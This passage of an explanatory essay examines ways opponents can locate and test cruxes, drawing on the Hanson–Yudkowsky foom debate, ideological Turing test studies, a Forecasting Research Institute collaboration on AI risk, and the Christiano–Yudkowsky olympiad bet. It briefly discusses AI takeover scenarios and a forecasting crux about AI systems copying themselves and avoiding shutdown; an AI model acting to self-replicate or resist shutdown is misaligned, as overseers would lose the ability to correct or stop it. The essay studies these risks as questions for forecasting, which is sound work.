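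Two days later, Yudkowsky posted "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of 14 positions with almost no arguments for them. He wrote that this went "tremendously against my grain", but it was close to what CFAR recommends. The list corrected Hanson on an important point by stating that programmers must not write their own values into a Friendly AI. Hanson also learned from it that Yudkowsky could give up the one-week timescale and keep his conclusion.

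Nine of the 14 positions concerned an AI's values and how to get them right. None directly explained why rival projects could not keep up, although Hanson had named locality as the sticking point four days earlier. The closest was a remark that an AI could learn enough from a few programmers and a large pool of electronic data. Hanson commented on the list but did not write his own. If both men had written lists and marked the positions their estimates depended on, the gap would have been easy to see.

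They might also have noticed that Hanson's best candidate for a crux, the number of powerful insights into architecture, was probably a crux only for Hanson, because Yudkowsky thought he had other routes to a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky did make the question more precise by saying they should ask first whether compact insights exist and then, separately, whether anyone will find them in reasonable time.

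Some of the trouble came from simpler misunderstandings. On 10 December, Hanson quoted Yudkowsky asking himself how much of AI comes down to large insights, then presented a passage about the flaws of the human brain as Yudkowsky's answer. Yudkowsky replied that the passage did not answer that question, which he had only happened to be thinking about that day. CFAR advises people to write each claim on paper or a whiteboard and keep to the agreed wording until someone asks to change it. Doing so would probably have prevented this mistake.

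The economist they considered asking to referee would have judged only how well tested Hanson's model was. An outsider could have been more useful as an interpreter. In CFAR's three-person version, the least active person tries to work out how the other two are talking past each other and offers a translation.

### Stating the opponent's case

Hanson's portraits of Yudkowsky were informal attempts at an ideological Turing test. Such a test requires a person to present an opponent's view so well that people who hold it take him for one of them, just as the original Turing test requires a computer to pass for a human in conversation. According to Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test*, the economist Bryan Caplan coined the term in response to Paul Krugman, who had written that liberals can explain what conservatives think because liberals listen to conservatives.

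Econlib describes a forerunner from 1972, in which people with hawkish and dovish views on war wrote statements for both sides. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawkish statements written by doves, but only 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected nine dovish statements written by hawks and eight written by other doves. The doves had clearly exaggerated the hawks' views, while the hawks had hardly exaggerated the doves' views. People may exaggerate because an extreme opponent is easier to dismiss, and a test that rewards accuracy gives them a reason not to.

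Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, asked 600 people in Britain for three arguments on each side of Brexit, Covid vaccines or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them. An argument for the side its writer opposed passed as genuine if people who held that view agreed with it at least as much as with the average genuine one. About 54% of these imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

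This test was fairly lenient. Before anyone rated the arguments, the researchers put them into the first person and removed sarcastic or insulting remarks, which would have given many imitators away. Non-vegans were also lukewarm about their own side's arguments, so a vegan's imitation could pass even if non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When Brand and colleagues counted only imitations that non-vegans agreed with, the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%.

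People in the study who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. So Hanson and Yudkowsky may not have understood each other even after a month of posts.

In an American experiment described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 people wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half were pretending to belong to the other party. Another 746 people tried to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party. A computer model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the real and fake ones did differ. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates. Writers could not predict how convincing their own statements would be.

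Mike Yeomans found a less encouraging result in *The straw man effect* (2022). He paid Americans to describe the most common arguments for and against Obama's health care reform, and they represented the other side poorly. Perhaps the topic made the difference, or it is harder to list an opponent's arguments than to write a general statement. A short statement is an easy test in any case, because anyone can write "I am a Republican", as one reader of the American experiment pointed out, and nobody can question the writer.

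Hanson had a harder task than these participants. Most Americans constantly hear what both parties think, but Yudkowsky had worked out much of his view himself, and few other people held it. Yudkowsky would have been the best judge of an imitation. Brand and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule for such a case, which is to restate an opponent's position so well that he thanks you and wishes he had put it that way.

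By that standard, Hanson failed in November and again in December. Yudkowsky did little better, because his picture of Hanson's future left out the faster emulations Hanson had discussed. Yudkowsky had already noticed part of the problem under "AI Go Foom", where he told Hanson that Hanson wrongly expected to know what Yudkowsky would say next, and that he did not feel he knew what Hanson would say next either. If they had kept revising their summaries until each accepted the other's, they would have caught these misunderstandings within days.

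Hanson and Yudkowsky might also have moved closer together just by arguing for each other's side. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 people, most of them students, defended either their own view or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Some only wrote, and others debated by anonymous chat. They won a bonus if judges thought they had the better argument and sincerely believed it. Those who argued the opposite side moved towards it, by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating, and some of the shift remained two to six weeks later. They moved about as far whether or not the judges had found them convincing.

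The study does not show whether writing works better than debating, because Gamba and colleagues ran all the debates first and the writing sessions later, with only 52 people. The results also give a reason for caution, because chance decided who argued the opposite side, and people moved towards it whether or not it had the better case. Hanson and Yudkowsky could have swapped sides for a week and ended up closer to 5% without either learning anything about AI.

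Passing the test also would not have told them where to look next. Hanson could have learned to imitate a believer in foom perfectly and still not have known which of Yudkowsky's 14 positions the conclusion depended on.

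## Testing cruxes with forecasts, bets and joint studies

Conditional probabilities can show how much a conclusion depends on a particular claim. Suppose Alice gives a foom a probability of 10% and Bob gives it 1%, like the two figures from 2008. They want to know how much their estimates depend on whether one AI project will stay ahead of every rival for a full year within the next ten years. Each estimates how likely such a lead is, and how likely a foom would be with and without it.

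| | Alice | Bob | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foom, as things stand | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| The event happens | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Foom, if the event happens | 18% | 10.5% | 7.5 points |
| Foom, if it does not | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

The gap of 9 points will shrink to 7.5 if the event happens and to 1.5 if it doesn't. Alice thinks these are equally likely, so she expects an average gap of 4.5 points. Bob is 95% sure the event won't happen, so he expects an average of 1.8.

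The two averages differ because each expects the other to do the moving. Alice can't expect her own estimate to go up or down, since half of 18% plus half of 2% is the 10% she started with. But if she is right about the event, Bob's estimate will rise to 5.5% on average. Bob expects to stay at 1% and expects Alice to fall to 2.8%. Each calculation follows the same rule:

expected move by the other person = difference over the event × how much the event matters to the other person

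Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the event differ by 45 percentage points. Bob's estimate of the chance of a foom would differ by 10 points depending on whether the event happens, and Alice's would differ by 16. So Alice expects that learning the outcome will move Bob's estimate by 4.5 points on average (45% of 10), and Bob expects it to move Alice's by 7.2 (45% of 16).

They can't expect a question to bring them closer if they already agree on how likely each answer is, however important the question is. Suppose both gave the event a 50% chance, and Bob's estimate for a foom would be 1.5% if the event happened and 0.5% if it didn't. They would end up either 16.5 or 1.5 points apart. The average is 9 points, the same as their current gap.

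Bob's low estimate also limits how much an event can raise it. If he gives an event a 50% chance, seeing it happen can't raise his estimate for a foom above 2%, because half of any higher figure would be more than his current 1%. Only an event he thinks unlikely could raise his estimate to 10%.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Alice's odds are now 11 times Bob's. They would be about 1.9 times his if the event happened and 4.1 times if it didn't. So the two end up closest in odds if the event happens, even though the gap in percentage points is smallest if it doesn't.

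### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find such cruxes among people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. In April and May 2023, the 22 participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls.

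The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in the field suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 sceptics were two experts in the field and nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
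| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Most of the small change in estimates came from the concerned group, and the arguments don't seem to explain much of it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had started getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

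Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which Hanson and Yudkowsky often could not do. These results make it less likely that the two men would have converged if they had been able to, although 22 people chosen because they disagreed strongly are not a typical sample.

The best short-term crux for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress brought no such finding. For a typical pair of opponents, though, the answer would reduce the gap on average from 22.7 to about 21.5 points, or by about 5%. If each crux removed the same share of the remaining gap, halving it would take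 13 cruxes. In practice it would probably take more, because the answers to such questions tend to be correlated.

The limit on how far Bob can update explains part of this. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% and gives an event a 20% chance can't go above 0.6% when it happens. To reach the concerned group's 20%, he would need to see an event he had given a 0.6% chance or less.

The Forecasting Research Institute separately measured how much a question matters to one person, which it calls the value of information. In an example from its *adversarial collab* files, Eve gives an AI catastrophe a 3% chance whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures a hundred people before 2030, so the cyberattack question has no value for her. At least half the participants in each group had some question that was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The effect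 is larger than those percentages may suggest. With a question of that quality, one concerned person would lower their forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened, and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't.

But the questions that mattered most to one group mostly did not matter to the other. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Neither group seemed to have strong cruxes about AI's near-term economic effects or its progress on particular skills, although people often argue about both. Investigating one group's uncertainties would often not have changed the other group's views.

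The two groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years, including harm short of extinction. They disagreed much more about when it would happen. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and put more weight on arguments with several steps. This is very close to Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over reference classes, though the question was different.

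The institute suggested that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this isn't mathematically necessary, because a single question would cut their gap by at least half on average. The institute's suggestion is more plausible after a long discussion, when people have already worked through the easy cruxes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

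One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Members may simply follow their peers, but the institute thought it more likely that they trust their peers' reasoning and would take a change of mind as a sign that those peers had learned something important. If so, both groups already treat opinions as evidence, but mainly the opinions of people on their own side.

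### Better questions and a record of forecasts

This method's usefulness depends on the questions people think of. From May 2022 to October 2023, the institute worked with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters on a way to find better questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes asking experts to draw simplified networks of events, in which each branch shows how the answer to one question would change the probability of the next.

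The simplest such tree has two branches. In an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, someone who wants to know whether Google's owner, Alphabet, will decline estimates the chance twice, once assuming that the search engine Bing wins at least 5% of the market and once assuming that it doesn't. Two people might agree about Bing's prospects and about Alphabet's but disagree about how much Bing's success would affect Alphabet, and ordinary forecasts wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

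The experts' trees led up to the question of whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. The public can now forecast that question and the four earlier ones the study found most informative, separately and in pairs, on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) page.

The post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing an opponent's whole tree and filling in one's own probabilities. Hanson could have done this with the premises behind a local foom. If he had given three of them a high probability and the fourth a very low one, the two men would have known to discuss the fourth. If he thought the tree left out something important, such as competitors who copy the leader, he could have added a branch.

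The study of cruxes followed an earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters also disagreed widely about the risks to humanity. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, neither group persuaded the other to change its long-term estimates by much. A follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later occurred.

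That is a serious mistake, and it should reduce anyone's trust in the superforecasters' view of how fast AI improves, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The participants in the 2023 study mostly did not regard progress on particular skills as a strong crux, so a sceptic could consistently admit the mistake and keep a low estimate of the risk. The institute left open how far a good record on questions about 2030 should make us trust someone's forecast for 2100.

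### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for something to bet on. Christiano thought AI would transform the world, but through steady improvement shared by many companies. He argued that if some AI could foom in a day, a weaker one built years earlier could have done so in a month, so the slower foom would have happened first. Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might well come from an odd prototype that had earned almost nothing.

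Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept describing past developments as victories without having predicted them, and asked him for predictions about the years to 2025. They first discussed Codex, an early AI programming assistant. Christiano guessed that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a huge leap in two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" besides Christiano's path. Christiano wanted a specific number to bet over or under, but they didn't find one.

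Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to a bet on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended or transformed everything. Yudkowsky doubted this, because he expected regulation to keep AI out of most industries until it was too late. But as Christiano pointed out, Yudkowsky could win this bet only if the world ended first.

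By November, Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought the result might refute Christiano's view of steady progress. After they went through the numbers, Christiano guessed that the efficiency of such programs had grown fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the third, so a fourfold gain did not look to him like a break in the pattern. He added that nobody can win by pointing to isolated surprises, because a person who expects more surprises must also lose credit whenever nothing surprising happens.

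Judging between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts requires counting the fields where no sudden jump happened as well as those where one did. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a jump a 30% chance in each of ten fields, and Christiano gives it 10%. If one field jumps, that jump was more probable on Yudkowsky's figures, but the full record of all ten fields is about three times as probable on Christiano's. If three fields jump, the full record is almost five times as probable on Yudkowsky's.

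Yudkowsky and Christiano found few other candidates for a bet. They agreed that machine translation would be good and cheap but earn little money. Yudkowsky named three things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a single AI model that costs $10 trillion to train. Christiano expected neither before AI became dangerous, so Yudkowsky had guessed his opponent's predictions wrongly and still had no bet.

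### The mathematical olympiad

One disagreement did survive, about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. In this contest, the world's best school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano first put the chance at less than 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at old problems and finding that a lucky set of questions could make gold much easier. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more.

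Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out how much credit each man would gain from the result. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. An onlooker who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI won gold, the onlooker should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later called this too strong as advice to onlookers, since neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

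He also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, from 25% to about 40%. Because he gave gold only an 8% chance, his estimate for a hard takeoff should have fallen only slightly, to about 28%, if no AI won.

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, enough for silver. Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that a single general model, Gemini Deep Think, had solved five a year later and scored 35 of 42 points. The contest's own markers graded the model's answers. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's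 announcement of a gold-level result under the contest's time limits.

Christiano wrote on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede to Yudkowsky if someone credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough problems for gold. The market later resolved to "yes", and Yudkowsky won. A reader of Christiano's original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

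Yudkowsky won because he had given the outcome a higher probability than his opponent had, though both expected it not to happen. One reader had put the chance at 30% in 2022, and so earned nearly twice as much credit as Yudkowsky. Early prices on the market implied an even higher chance.

The medal also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two hard problems but had only one that year. The five problems the AIs solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and neither company's model solved the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. Christiano had thought in 2022 that the medal depended too much on luck, so he made a separate prediction, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky did not take the other side of that prediction.

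Even without the luck, the bet would have been a poor test of the two men's theories. Christiano's theory predicted steady progress in technologies in which companies invest heavily. He noted that few people had worked on automatic theorem proving, so there was no trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky also seem to have agreed about which methods were promising. The result is therefore some evidence of who had the better feel for one neglected field, but only weak evidence about whether AI will take off gradually.

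### What two opposing groups could agree on

In April 2025 two widely read publications made incompatible predictions about AI in the coming decade. *AI 2027* was a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates very quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread gradually, as earlier technologies had. That November, members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

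They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that it might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029. They also agreed that nobody should put AI in sole charge of critical systems, because alignment was unsolved. They wanted companies to be open about their work and accept outside audits, and they wanted governments to be able to follow what was happening and notice any secret attempt at rapid self-improvement.

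They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger AI arrives, and that this stronger AI would not behave like one if it arrived and people used it in the next few years. This moved much of the dispute to how soon that AI will come. Hanson and Yudkowsky never reached a comparable agreement. Hanson would not have accepted that a powerful enough AI would leave its rivals behind, which was the claim he most wanted to discuss.

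Still, the joint statement settled none of the groups' main differences, and a forecast they agree on can't settle them. If both sides think AI will probably still make silly mistakes in 2029, seeing it make them that year will favour neither side. An earlier guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology has one section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview when committed to the other.

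The forecasts in *AI 2027* are specific enough to check, which is an advantage over most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote. But the scenario depends chiefly on how much AI speeds up its own development, which is hard to observe. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the forecasters estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as they had predicted, but that AI was speeding up its own development by only 17% of the predicted amount. One of them replied that the 17% figure was an educated guess, and that it was so low mainly because they had since changed their minds about the starting point.

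### Opponents who design an experiment together

One scientific procedure for disputes like these is adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a study together and agree beforehand what each theory predicts. Daniel Kahneman proposed it as an alternative to the usual exchange of critical papers and angry replies. He recommended a neutral arbiter, who could keep the data and settle disagreements over the design.

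Clark (2022) argues for joint studies by opponents in a set of slides. Scientists' existing beliefs affect how they judge research, including their own, and researchers often choose methods that favour the conclusions they prefer. Choosing methods this way is harder when both sides have to approve the method before they see the results.

The procedure works best when the two sides have something to measure immediately. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. In 2023 they concluded that happiness levels off only for about the unhappiest fifth of people. The older survey's questions could not distinguish degrees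 of happiness among people who were already fairly happy.

One large joint study, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), used a sample of 6,181 Americans to test three rival hypotheses about politics and people's willingness to change their beliefs. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have tried using AI to help opponents work together (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

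A test of two theories of consciousness, published in *Nature* in 2025, had a less clear result. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and in humans it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and laboratories that favoured neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters.

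The first theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers mostly failed to find the second burst. The second theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Those areas carried information about the image throughout, but the researchers did not find lasting synchronisation. Each theory therefore passed some tests and failed others that its own supporters had approved.

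Neither side gave up its theory. In 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Supporters could reasonably reply that a failed prediction did not refute the central idea, because they had needed extra assumptions to derive a brain-scan pattern from it. But a supporter who says this only after the failure is in the same position as Hanson or Yudkowsky explaining a development in AI that seems to count against his view. The study's main achievement was to put the predictions on record, so everyone could see which ones failed.

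An adversarial collaboration about foom would be much harder to design, because researchers can't run hundreds of takeoffs the way they can show pictures of faces to hundreds of people. Opponents could jointly study smaller questions, such as how quickly rivals copy a leading AI company's improvements or how much faster research goes when AI does more of it. They would first have to agree on how much each possible answer should change their estimates of the probability of foom.

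### Why early tests are hard to find

Forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead people look, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*. But distance alone doesn't explain why Yudkowsky and Christiano found so few differences about the next four years, because people who disagree about 2100 can also make different predictions for next year.

The difficulty came partly from the theories themselves. Yudkowsky was confident about where AI would end up but much less confident about the path there. He told Christiano that, with rare exceptions, the future is not very predictable. A theory like that is compatible with almost any short-run result, so short-run bets rarely count for or against it. Christiano was willing to bet on nearly anything, but he expected his theory to hold best once companies were spending enormous sums on the technology. When Yudkowsky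 pointed to a surprising advance, Christiano could often answer that the field was still too small. Yudkowsky complained that every present-day example turned out to be too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

The theories also differ most about what happens once AI can do research without people. Before then, a believer in foom and a believer in gradual progress may both expect steady improvement. By the time their predictions differ, there may be little time left to act on what a test shows.

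Forgone interest discourages long bets. Suppose Alice and Bob each stake £100 on what happens in ten years, and the winner takes the £200. At 5% interest, either could have turned £100 into £163 without betting, so each should accept only if more than 81% sure of winning. They might disagree by 50 percentage points and both sensibly refuse. A bookmaker could solve this problem by paying interest on the stakes. Christiano also noticed that a person who bets on doom can't collect. To get around this, the doubter can pay first, and the believer can pay back a larger sum if the world survives. But that amounts to a loan, and the believer may take it because she needs the money rather than because she expects doom.

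Tetlock and Peter Scoblic recommend replacing one distant question with clusters of nearer ones that give early signs of which future is coming. For Hanson and Yudkowsky, these could have included how long the leading AI project stays ahead, how much of a new system its builders take from others, and how many months a rival takes to match it. No single answer would show whether a foom was coming, but if both men had written down in 2008 how each answer would change their estimates, they would have had several results to compare by now.
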